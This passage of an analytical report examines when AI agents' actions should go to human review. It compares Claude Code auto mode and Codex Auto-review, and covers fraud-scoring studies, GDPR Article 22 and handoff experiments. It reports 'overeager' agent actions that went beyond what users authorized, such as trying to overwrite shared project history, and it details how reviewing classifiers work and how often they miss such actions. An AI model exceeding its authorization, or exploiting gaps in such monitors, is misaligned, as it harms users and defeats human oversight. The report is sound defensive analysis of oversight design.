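Coding agents offer the clearest examples of one tool with very different consequences. The command `git push` uploads code to a shared store called a repository. Uploading a company's code to its own private repository is routine, but the same command leaks the code if the repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes checking whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs.

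The state of the files can matter as much as the call's arguments. The command `git reset --hard` discards any changes that the programmer hasn't saved to the project's history, which can destroy a day's work but does no harm if there are no such changes. Anthropic's software therefore now gives its classifier the current state of the repository before such a command runs.

What a name refers to can also change during a session. A programmer's computer stores the address of a repository under a short name, and an agent could point that name to a different address. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code trusts only the addresses configured when the session began. The retailer needs the same protection for "refund to the card on file", which is safe only if nobody replaced the card a few minutes earlier.

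Approval rules that are too broad let dangerous calls skip review. When OpenAI (2026) uses its coding agent, Codex, internally, it lets commands that view or list proposed code changes run without approval, but it doesn't exempt every command of the same program. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that approved all commands for running a programming language, such as any command starting with `python`. Such a rule approves almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to another computer.

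A retailer could make the same mistake with a general "update record" tool. If one argument names the field to change, the tool can fix a typo in an order note or replace a bank account number. The retailer should either classify calls by field or, more simply, build a separate tool for each kind of change.

### Limits on amounts and totals

The amount of a refund also affects whether it is worth reviewing. Suppose 8% of refunds are wrong, whatever their size, and a wrong refund costs the retailer the amount refunded. The expected loss is then 40 cents on a 5-dollar refund and 400 dollars on a 5,000-dollar refund. A review costs 4 dollars, which is 8% of 50 dollars, so it pays for itself on refunds above 50 dollars.

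The retailer's 3,000 weekly refunds might break down as follows. The sizes are invented, but they average 40 dollars, as before.

| Size of refund | Refunds a week | Average amount | Weekly loss without review | Weekly cost of reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 dollars | 1,800 | 15 dollars | 2,160 dollars | 7,200 dollars |
| Over 25 and up to 50 dollars | 900 | 40 dollars | 2,880 dollars | 3,600 dollars |
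| Above 50 dollars | 300 | 190 dollars | 4,560 dollars | 1,200 dollars |

If people review only the refunds above 50 dollars and catch every error among them, the retailer saves 3,360 dollars a week. In the earlier comparison, where every wrong refund cost 40 dollars, a critic with an AUROC of 0.70 saved 1,790 dollars and one with 0.85 saved 4,140. The 50-dollar limit doesn't separate right refunds from wrong ones, but it does well because a tenth of the refunds account for almost half of the expected loss. It would save nothing at a shop where every refund was about 40 dollars.

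A limit on single calls doesn't cap the total, however. An agent that issues ten refunds of 45 dollars to one customer passes the check each time and pays out 450 dollars. A customer who discovers the limit can ask for 49 dollars at a time. The cost rule doesn't help, because it applies to each action separately.

The retailer can close this gap with limits on running totals. A refund goes to a person if it would bring the customer's 30-day total above, say, 150 dollars. A second limit covers all customers together, in case a faulty update makes the agent grant refunds too freely. Refunds of 50 dollars or less normally come to 63,000 dollars a week, or 9,000 a day. With a daily cap of 15,000 dollars on unreviewed refunds, an agent that started paying everyone 50 dollars would have to stop after 300 refunds.

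Together, these rules give the retailer a finer set of classes.

| Tool | Details of the call | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | The signed-in customer's order | Runs it |
| Order lookup | Anyone else's order | Refuses it |
| Refund | Up to 50 dollars and within the totals | Runs it, unless another signal calls for review |
| Refund | Above 50 dollars, or over a total | Sends it to a person |
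| Refund | More than the customer paid for the order | Refuses it |
| Change of payout account | Any | Sends it to a person |

The software refuses some calls outright because they can't be correct, such as a refund larger than the purchase. This saves the 4 dollars it would cost to have a person check each one. Not counting refunds that exceed a running total, the rules send about 1,300 of the 10,000 weekly actions to people, which costs 5,200 dollars a week.

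The retailer can also move a tool into a safer class by changing how the tool works. Suppose the retailer holds payments for three days after a change of payout account and sends a notice to the customer's old contact address. If customers stop nine in ten wrong changes during the hold, the average cost of an error falls from 400 dollars to 40, ignoring the cost of the delay. The confidence needed to act without review then falls from 99% to 90%, which is much easier for a critic to reach.

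### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Some calls are too varied for fixed rules, and two large AI companies have built systems that combine tool classes with a critic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the programmer to approve most of these actions. Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It replaces most of the approval requests with automatic decisions.

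Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. A call stops at the earliest tier that can approve it.

1. An allowlist approves tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode sets aside the broad ones, like the rule for any `python` command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without further checks. Programmers normally keep old versions of these files, so they can inspect and undo an edit.
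3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. This includes most commands, requests to websites, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model processes the same information again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage runs on only a few.

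In both stages, the model compares the action with more than 20 blocking rules. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The model then checks whether a short list of exceptions applies and whether the user authorized the action. It is supposed to judge the action's real effect, not its wording, so if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the model examines what the program does.

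The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic withheld these to stop the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and to keep hostile text in files from reaching the classifier. Adding them made the classifier worse at recognizing actions that went too far. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested. This supports the earlier suggestion that the retailer hide the agent's explanation from its critic at first.

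When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It stops and hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Like the failure limit in OpenAI's guide, this rule brings in a person after repeated problems, even if no single one would justify it.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic tested the March 2026 version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. Employees had refused these actions at the time, or someone had flagged them afterwards.

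| Version of the classifier | False alarms (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 overeager actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

A false alarm here is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, whether or not a person sees it. The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can release actions but never block new ones. It can therefore reduce false alarms but not misses, and it adds a miss whenever it releases a harmful action.

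The false alarm rate is based on plenty of data, but the 17% miss rate corresponds to only about nine of 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fits such a small sample reasonably well, runs from about 9% to 30%, which includes the 11% that auto mode missed in Anthropic's later study with 1,053 testers. But the interval doesn't account for how Anthropic found the cases. The 52 don't include overeager actions that nobody noticed, and those may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

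Whether the reasoning stage is worth its extra misses depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the stage removes about 810 false alarms and adds about one miss per 10,000 actions. At that rate, it is worth using unless one miss is worse than roughly 780 false alarms.

The same trade could lose the retailer money. Suppose 2% of its 1,000 weekly payout changes are wrong, and a classifier with the same error rates chooses which ones people review. With the reasoning stage, reviewers would check 79 fewer correct changes, saving about 320 dollars, but two more wrong ones would get through, at an extra cost of about 820 dollars. The retailer would do better to use only the fast filter.

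In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had approved it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user had not mentioned overwriting it. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar later one. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

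A programmer usually has the authority to approve changes to a project, but the retailer's customer can't authorize their own refund. That depends on the retailer's refund policy, and software can check much of it against the order record. When the customer's consent does matter, as with a payout change, the software can prompt the signed-in customer to confirm the exact account number, so the critic doesn't have to infer what an earlier "yes, go ahead" covered.

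Anthropic has since changed the default classifier from Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, so the March figures may no longer describe the system well. The company has also added a category of actions, such as sending code or secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How Codex Auto-review compares

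OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, separates routine actions from risky ones with a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review, whichever tool the agent uses. To act outside the sandbox, Codex has to request approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user.

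*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) illustrates its results with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280, leaving 720 for review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

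Most of that reduction comes from the sandbox, which settles 93% of actions without any model's judgment. OpenAI's *Auto-review* concludes from this that if too many routine actions reach the reviewer, the company should redraw the sandbox's boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. The retailer could likewise raise its 50-dollar refund limit if people kept approving nearly every refund just above it.

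The two products also differ in what the reviewer reads and in how their makers tested them.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a reviewer | Read-only tools, edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages and tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real calls | About 0.9% of reviewed requests |
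| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Blocks that stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The table can't show which product is safer, because its figures come from different sets of cases. OpenAI tested misses on invented cases, which may be easier to recognize than real ones. Its 0.9% is the share of requests that the reviewer denied in a comparison with users' own approvals. Some of those denials may have been correct, since users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't. Both companies were also evaluating their own products.

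The companies disagree about whether the reviewer should see the results of earlier tool calls. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see them, and Anthropic concedes that it therefore can't tell whether the agent found a job number in the system or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer sees the results and can look up missing facts itself. For refunds, a critic that can't see the order record would be nearly useless. The retailer can have the critic read the record directly from the database, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

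Auto-review also handles consent more narrowly. If a user overrules a denial, the approval covers only that exact action, for one retry, and the reviewing agent can still refuse. The retailer could treat a supervisor's approval the same way, so that it covers a refund of 180 dollars on one order but not the customer's next refund request.

Neither system's reviewer checks the actions that its rules let through. As Trębacz and colleagues point out, an agent can do harm within the sandbox without Auto-review examining the action. At the retailer, the reviewer doesn't see the 2,700 weekly refunds of 50 dollars or less, which lose about 5,000 dollars a week at an error rate of 8%. Reviewing them all would cost more than twice that, so reducing the loss requires a signal that identifies which of these refunds are likely to be wrong.

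## What does a customer's history add, and when is it unfair to use it?

Two 40-dollar refunds look identical to a rule that checks only the tool and the amount. One may come from a customer who has already contacted the retailer twice about the same parcel, and the other from someone who has never had a problem. Customer history, meaning what the retailer's records contain about the customer before the present case, can separate the two. (Frustration during the conversation itself is a different signal.)

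### Failure, cost and misuse

Some customer records help predict whether the agent will get a case wrong. A second contact about the same order, for example, may mean that the first answer failed. Suppose repeat contacts are twice as common before wrong refunds as before right ones. If 8% of refunds are wrong, a repeat contact raises the odds of an error from 8:92 to 16:92, or about a 15% chance. That is above the 10% at which a refund becomes worth reviewing.

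Unusual contract terms can also cause an agent to make mistakes. If a business customer has negotiated 90 days for returns and the agent's instructions allow 30, the agent will wrongly refuse every return made between day 31 and day 90. In this case, showing the agent the contract is cheaper than paying a person to correct each refusal.

Other records help the retailer judge how serious an error would be, such as the customer's balance or signs that the customer needs the money for rent. Notes about vulnerable customers often include health data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, protects more strictly than ordinary data. The retailer can often record what the customer needs, such as a phone call before any change to payment details, without recording why.

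A third group of records points to misuse. It includes a string of disputed refunds, or a password change an hour before a request to change the payout account. In such a case, the agent can follow the policy and still pay a thief. A reviewer who reads the same conversation may be fooled too, so if the password changed recently, the requester should have to prove their identity before anyone judges the request.

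The same fact about a customer can lower the estimated probability of an error and raise its estimated cost. Suppose 2% of payout changes are wrong and each error costs 400 dollars, for an expected loss of 8 dollars per change. Among customers of ten years' standing, only 1% might be wrong, but the retailer might owe those customers 1,200 dollars on average, for an expected loss of 12 dollars. Their changes should come first in the queue even though they are half as likely to be wrong. Adding "years as a customer" to a single risk score can't represent both effects, so a company needs separate estimates of probability and cost.

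Tenure also belongs to the account rather than the person using it, so a thief who takes over a ten-year-old account gets its good record.

### What IBM learned from escalated tickets

In *Customer Support Ticket Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering*, Montgomery, Damian and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which support tickets IBM's customers would escalate to management. They had 2.5 million tickets from 127,000 customers, who had escalated about 10,000 of them. One researcher spent two months at an IBM site learning how support staff judged the risk of escalation, and the team turned the information staff used into 57 measures.

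The final model flagged 12% of tickets, including 87% of those that escalated. Because escalations are rare, staff would still have had to review about 35 ordinary tickets for each one that escalated. A version that used the raw ticket data flagged 19% of tickets and found 79% of the escalations.

Measures of the customer's record made up about 30% of the model's total feature importance, which reflects how much each input contributed to its predictions. Recent records mattered far more than old ones. The number of escalations closed in the past 12 weeks had an importance of 3.95%, compared with 0.04% for the customer's lifetime count.

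The researchers added these shorter periods after reviewing ten escalated tickets with IBM staff. An early version of the model had rated five of them as high-risk from the start. All five came from customers with more than 200 closed tickets, and the model had learned to treat a long record as a sign of risk in itself.

A live system would probably do worse than 87%. The researchers split the tickets at random, so the model could learn from later tickets while predicting earlier ones. They also recorded inputs just before each ticket escalated or closed, including the number of days open, which isn't known when a ticket arrives. Removing history, which had an importance of 30%, wouldn't necessarily cut accuracy by 30%, because other inputs could partly make up for it.

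IBM's model predicted complaints, whereas the retailer wants to predict wrong actions. IBM's customers also averaged about 20 tickets each, while many shoppers contact a retailer once. The retailer can still borrow IBM's use of recent counts. For example, it could count how many times in the past 12 weeks a person had to correct the agent's work for this customer.

### Payments and account takeovers

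Fraud researchers can run stricter tests, because a company eventually learns which payments were fraudulent. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the payments company Ant International that uses up to 300 of a user's past transactions to score a new one. The company intervenes in only the riskiest 0.5% of payments, because each intervention inconveniences someone who is probably honest.

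From June to October 2026, Ant International randomly assigned about 28 million payments to this model or to one of two others. For small and medium-sized merchants, all three at first scored payments without blocking any, so that blocking couldn't hide which ones were risky. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked highest contained 30% of the risky ones, 60 times what a random 0.5% would be expected to contain. The previous system's top 0.5% contained 7%. The two systems differ in more than their use of history, so the gap doesn't measure the value of history alone.

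In the earlier tests on recorded data from the same business, 77% of payments had no past transactions for the model to read. The other 23% contained 86% of the risk, so a payment with a history was about 20 times as likely to be risky as one without. A rule that sent every new customer to review would have covered 77% of payments but only 14% of the risk. Other businesses may show the opposite pattern, so the retailer should measure its own.

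The order and timing of events can reveal more than the amount of activity. Han and colleagues describe a user who switched cards after a rejection, switched both card and device after a second, and succeeded on the third attempt, 120 seconds after the first. They also describe "account warming", in which a fraudster gradually makes ordinary-looking purchases before the fraud. A clean history can therefore be part of the fraud, so the retailer shouldn't let it cancel out a warning such as a new device.

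A study at the American bank Capital One is closer to the retailer's payout changes. In *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues (2025) scored online sessions in which someone attempted a high-risk transaction, such as a transfer. They trained their models on eight months of sessions, tuned them on two and tested them on five more.

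| What the model used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The session by itself | 0.798 |
| Also earlier sessions with the same account, device or internet address | 0.823 |
| Also which of those earlier sessions were confirmed frauds | 0.845 |

The gain grew as the researchers extended the history from one day to 120 days, the longest period they tried. Together with IBM's result, this favors keeping months of history rather than a lifetime's. The improvement in AUROC is modest, but it may understate the value of history if the bank's existing measures already summarized some of it. The paper also claims that inconvenience to honest customers fell by more than 50%, but gives no supporting figures.

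### How little history a login check needs

Risk-based authentication asks for extra proof of identity only when a login looks unusual for that user. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of the Norwegian telecom company Telenor.

For each feature of a login, such as the browser, the risk score divides how common the feature is among all logins by how common it is among this user's logins. If a browser accounts for 10% of all logins but 80% of this user's, it cuts the score to an eighth. A browser the user has hardly ever used raises the score.

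The researchers simulated attackers who had the user's password and imitated the user's likely location and browser. For users with 12 past logins, blocking 99.5% of these attackers meant asking the typical user for extra proof about once every 2.4 logins. Blocking 98% meant asking once every six. The system could also catch 78% of the 87 real account takeovers in the data while asking users once every six logins.

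Eight past logins were enough to block 99.5% of the imitators, and the typical user was asked for proof less than half the time. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier study of a much smaller service, also found that requests for proof fell as the login history grew and that a short history was usually enough. A retailer that wants to protect payout changes therefore has little reason to keep years of login records.

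People who logged in less than once a month fared worse. The system challenged them almost every time when it was set to block 99% of imitators. Browsers and internet addresses change over long gaps between logins. The formula also divides by the user's share of all logins, so infrequent users start with a higher risk score. The retailer can send these customers a one-time code at a phone number already on file before paying 4 dollars for a review.

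None of these studies measured whether history predicts an AI agent's own mistakes. The evidence is strongest for predicting misuse, because a fraudster behaves much the same whether a person or an agent answers. For repeat contacts and similar signs that the agent will fail, the retailer has to run its own test.

### Testing what history adds

The basic test compares a score based on the tool, the amount and the critic's output with one that also uses the customer's history. The retailer fits both scores on the same older cases, applies both to the same later ones, and has people review the same number of cases under each.

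For every case, the history must contain only what the records held at the time of the decision. The Capital One researchers counted an earlier session as fraud only if the bank had confirmed the fraud by the time of the new session. If the retailer uses today's records to score last spring's refunds, the test will include disputes that customers opened in the summer, which will make history look more useful than it is.

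The test has to include new customers and report their results separately. In this invented example, each score selects 600 of the week's 3,000 refunds for review.

| Customer | Refunds | Wrong refunds | Caught without history | Caught with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier orders | 900 | 90 | 45 | 36 |
| Earlier orders | 2,100 | 150 | 75 | 102 |
| All | 3,000 | 240 | 120 | 138 |

Using customer history catches 18 more wrong refunds a week, worth $720 at $40 each. But it catches nine fewer among new customers, because reviews have shifted toward customers with records. This shift is reasonable if the reviews now go to riskier refunds, but a fault if the model treats an empty record as a clean one. The retailer can tell which by checking the score's calibration on new customers alone.

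The comparison needs many checked cases. A random sample of 300 refunds would contain about 24 wrong ones, and a gain of this size would be only two of them. Checking all 3,000 refunds would cost 12,000 dollars, as much as history would save in 17 weeks. Past reviews are cheaper to use, but they cover only the cases that earlier rules sent to people. If history adds little in the test, the retailer should leave history out, since using it also brings legal duties and a risk of unfair treatment.

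### Objections to scoring people by their past

Records of past escalations partly reflect what staff chose to do. At IBM, when one ticket was escalated, staff commonly marked the customer's other tickets as escalated too, so the model partly learned that habit. Montgomery and colleagues repeated the test on about 3,500 escalations that involved only one ticket, and the model still found 85% of them.

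If a retailer's staff have always checked certain customers more closely, they will have found more errors and fraud among them, and a model trained on those records will send those customers' cases to review more often. The retailer can reduce the problem by training the model to predict whether each of the agent's actions was wrong, as judged by someone who can't see the customer's record.

A score based on complaints also rewards people who complain. A customer who argues over every parcel has a person review each case, while one who accepts a refund that is 20 dollars short leaves no complaint on record. Random checks will find some of the errors that customers don't report. The retailer can also let complaints expire after a few months, which IBM's importance figures suggest would reduce accuracy only slightly.

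A harder problem is that history can stand in for ethnicity, age or disability even if the retailer never records them. Customers who write in a second language may need to contact the retailer more often, and a postal code can reveal a lot about ethnicity. Telenor's results show how a group that goes online less often could face more checks without anyone intending it.

Deleting the sensitive trait from the data doesn't solve this, because the other fields can still reveal it. The retailer has to compare how many correct refunds go to review in each group and how long customers wait. It may need a voluntary survey to do so. If dropping postal codes means missing two more wrong refunds a week, at a cost of 80 dollars, but closes most of a gap between neighborhoods, the retailer should drop them.

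Ignoring history isn't always fairer, because the victims of account takeovers are customers too. Without a record of familiar devices, the retailer must either challenge everyone or let more thieves through. The case for using history is therefore much stronger for a recent password change than for a lifetime count of complaints.

Account value raises a different objection. Companies often want their best customers to reach a person sooner, but that is a business choice, and they shouldn't hide it in a risk score. Suppose the retailer reserves 200 reviews a week for its biggest spenders, whose refunds are wrong 3% of the time, and takes those reviews away from refunds with a 15% chance of error. Reviewers will then catch 6 wrong refunds instead of 30, which costs the retailer 960 dollars a week. The retailer may decide this is worth it, but it should count the money as spending on loyalty.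 It should include big spenders' lost business in the cost of an error only if wrong refunds drive them away.

### Adding a review or refusing service

A score can be strong enough to justify a review but far too weak to justify a refusal. If a company refused service to every customer whose ticket IBM's model flagged, it would turn away about 35 ordinary cases for each one that would have escalated. Reviewing a correct refund costs the retailer 4 dollars and makes the customer wait. If the retailer refuses the refund instead, the customer loses money they are owed, and no reviewer finds out that the score was wrong.

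A customer's history should therefore be able to add a check, but it should not be enough on its own to refuse a request. A customer with three disputed refunds can still be right about the fourth, so the reviewer should decide the fourth from the order and the delivery record.

EU law makes a similar distinction. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or explicit consent. A company that relies on either exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

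The ban can still apply when a person signs off on the score. A German lender rejected a woman's loan application after receiving unfavorable information from SCHUFA, a credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. The lender made the final decision, but in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

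The ruling applies most directly to a retailer that buys a fraud score from an outside company and follows it. A retailer that calculates its own score and acts on it automatically would have to comply with Article 22 even without the ruling. The same is true of a retailer whose agent refuses refunds by itself, whether or not the agent uses any customer history, at least where the customer has a legal right to the money.

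Sending a refund request to a person will usually affect the customer too little for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, because the customer still gets a decision on the facts a little later. That changes if the review is a formality. Suppose reviewers refuse 98% of the refunds that a misuse score flags. The retailer can test the score's influence by hiding it on a random sample of these cases. If reviewers refuse only 40% of the sample, the score has been determining the outcome, and the retailer should assume that Article 22 applies.

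The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a change to Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and the two sides must still negotiate a final text. Until they adopt one, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply as they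 stand.

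## Which signs in the conversation call for a person, and how early?

The retailer has a customer's record before the first message arrives, and the conversation adds more evidence. The customer may ask for a person, the agent may ask the same question for the third time, or an order number may match nothing in the database. Some of these signs should lead to a handoff regardless of the chance of error, while others only suggest that an error is more likely. Most of these handoffs are takeovers rather than approval gates.

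### Fixed rules and matters of degree

An explicit request for a person should always lead to a handoff, even if a critic gives the agent a 99% chance of being right. The cost rule depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, which doesn't matter if the customer no longer wants to deal with the agent.

A fixed rule should also send topics outside the agent's remit to a person. If a customer writes that a faulty heater burned their child, the retailer's agent has no policy or tool for the case, and a confident answer could do more damage than a hesitant one. The retailer can keep a list of such topics, but it still needs a model to recognize them in the customer's own words, and that detection can fail.

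Repeated failure suits a fixed rule because software can count it. When data is missing, the agent can usually ask the customer for it, so missing data becomes a reason for a handoff only if asking fails.

Conflicting data makes an error more likely but doesn't prove one. Suppose the customer's account disagrees with the order record in 20% of wrong refunds and 5% of right ones. Of the retailer's 3,000 weekly refunds, 186 would then show a conflict, and 48 of those (26%) would be wrong, well above the 10% at which a review pays for itself. Reviewing all 186 would cost $744 and prevent $1,920 in losses if reviewers caught every error.

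Frustration is also a matter of degree, and it is the hardest of these signs to measure.

### Where customers have a legal right to a person

In Spain, a customer's request for a person is enough to require a handoff. Article 8 of Law 10/2025, published in the official gazette on 27 December 2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), forbids companies from using answering machines or similar tools as their only form of customer service. A company that uses a chatbot must let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation, including the start. The person has to answer in real time and identify themselves.

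The law covers water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms and financial services, whatever the size of the company. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain, even from abroad, if they or their group had at least 250 workers, more than 50 million euros in turnover or a balance sheet above 43 million euros in the previous year. A sector's own customer service rules take precedence, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025). The law entered into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to Sinologic's *Are you a VoIP operator?*.

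Companies must also meet 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average". This wording mixes a percentage with an average, so it is unclear whether a company complies if its average wait is two minutes but one customer in ten waits eight.

The law may also apply to a retailer whose customers type into a chat window, because Article 8 mentions chatbots and electronic enquiries. Two summaries could suggest that it covers only phone calls. Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026) describes the personal service as one that companies provide over the telephone, and the government's summary, La Moncloa's *Parliament approves the Customer Services Law* (2025), refers to calls that companies may not handle with AI alone.

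EU law has no equivalent that lets consumers in all sectors demand human contact when they deal with a company's chatbot, according to Inside Privacy's *Transparency and Disclosure Obligations for AI Chatbots in Consumer Interactions*. The European Commission could propose one in its planned Digital Fairness Act. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, promised to propose the act before the end of 2026. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only significant automated decisions, so it wouldn't help a customer who wants to ask a person where a parcel is.

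### How counters turn cues into a decision

Most signs other than a request for a person are unreliable in a single message. For example, a customer who writes "This is useless" may mean the agent or a broken kettle.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a financial platform's support agent that separates noticing a cue from acting on it. After each message, a language model labels the topic and can propose a handoff to a person. Ordinary software then updates a record of the conversation, using the previous record, the model's cue, the agent's chosen action and the current topic. The record tracks clarifying questions and requests for a person. The software uses this record to decide whether to hand over the conversation, and it limits how often the agent can ask for clarification.

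Keeping the count outside the model makes repetition easier to catch, because a model can ask a question that looks reasonable on its own even though the customer has already answered four like it. The count also preserves a record of early failures, which can be lost when the system shortens the conversation history before each call to the model.

The software resets its count of failures when the topic changes, so two failures over a delivery don't trigger a handoff when the customer moves on to an invoice. But the count also resets when a customer gives up on one question and tries another. The retailer should keep a second count for the whole conversation. It should also hand the customer to a person at the first request, since making customers ask twice would be hard to reconcile with Spanish law.

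Reviewers judged 89.5% of 1,508 conversations with this system correct, compared with 79.0% of 1,508 with the older system, which only retrieved help articles. The two samples came from different entry points, so the customers may have differed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the counters. Wu and colleagues don't publish their thresholds or a separate accuracy figure for handoffs.

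For the retailer, a first set of rules might look like this. The numbers are starting points that it would have to test.

| Sign | What the software checks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | One clear request | Takeover at once |
| Topic outside the remit | Topic is on a fixed list, such as injuries | Takeover at once |
| Missing data | Agent has asked for the same fact twice | Takeover |
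| Failed attempts | Same tool call has failed twice, or customer has rejected two answers | Takeover |
| Conflicting data | Customer's account disagrees with the order record | Approval gate for any refund |
| Frustration | One flagged message | Agent offers a person |
| Frustration | Two flagged messages | Takeover |

The two steps for frustration balance false alarms against delay. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of calm messages, and its mistakes are independent. In a calm conversation with seven customer messages, it would have a 30% chance of raising at least one flag but only a 4% chance of raising two or more. But if it flags 70% of angry messages, the first flag comes after 1.4 angry messages on average and the second after 2.9. An offer at the first flag does little harm if a calm customer declines it.

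### What happened when people took over at Alibaba

A field experiment at Alibaba suggests, but can't prove, that such delays matter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. For the first two weeks, everyone worked as before. From 15 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that answered standardized questions and handled all their other chats themselves. The remaining 345 had no agent.

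Only 5.8% of chats in the study were standardized enough for the agent. It handled 11,507 of them under supervision, and the researchers paired 11,069 of those with similar chats that people had handled from start to finish.

Two programs monitored the agent's chats. One looked for questions beyond the agent's abilities (technical handoffs), and the other for frustration or doubts about the service (emotional handoffs). Workers could also step in before either program reacted. After any handoff, the worker finished the chat.

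The table compares the agent's chats with the human-handled chats they were paired with. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

| Type of handoff | Chats | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 4,879 | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional | 954 | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
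| Started by the worker | 1,362 | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
| None | 3,874 | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

Wang and colleagues took the percentage changes in duration directly from a regression on logarithms, which distorts large changes. After an exact conversion, durations are 21%, 50% and 10% longer for the three types of handoff, and 48% shorter for chats without a handoff.

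After a technical handoff, customers lost some time but were as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. This is good evidence for handing the chat over as soon as a question goes beyond what the agent can do. Emotional handoffs went worse on every measure.

Handoffs that workers started themselves did better than emotional ones. The difference in repeat contacts is about nine points, too large to put down to chance. The 0.4-point difference in ratings is less certain and could be due to chance, because customers rated only a minority of chats.

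A low rating may not mean that a chat needed a person. Customers rated chats without a handoff 0.858 points lower than similar chats with people, yet didn't come back more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's style even though the agent solved their problems. Weighting each type of chat by its share, chats without a handoff account for about two thirds of the total loss in ratings, and emotional handoffs for less than a fifth. Better handoffs for angry customers would therefore recover only a small part of the lost ratings.

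Ratings fell by 0.412 points across all the chats that the agent could take. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 points when the researchers analyzed the data by day, but this rise was not statistically significant. When they analyzed it by hour, the rise was 2.5 points and significant. The agent may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems than people did.

In the experiment, workers with an AI agent also switched away less often from the chats they still handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.091 points higher. Across all chats, service was 3.2% faster, with no significant change in ratings.

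### Why emotional handoffs went badly

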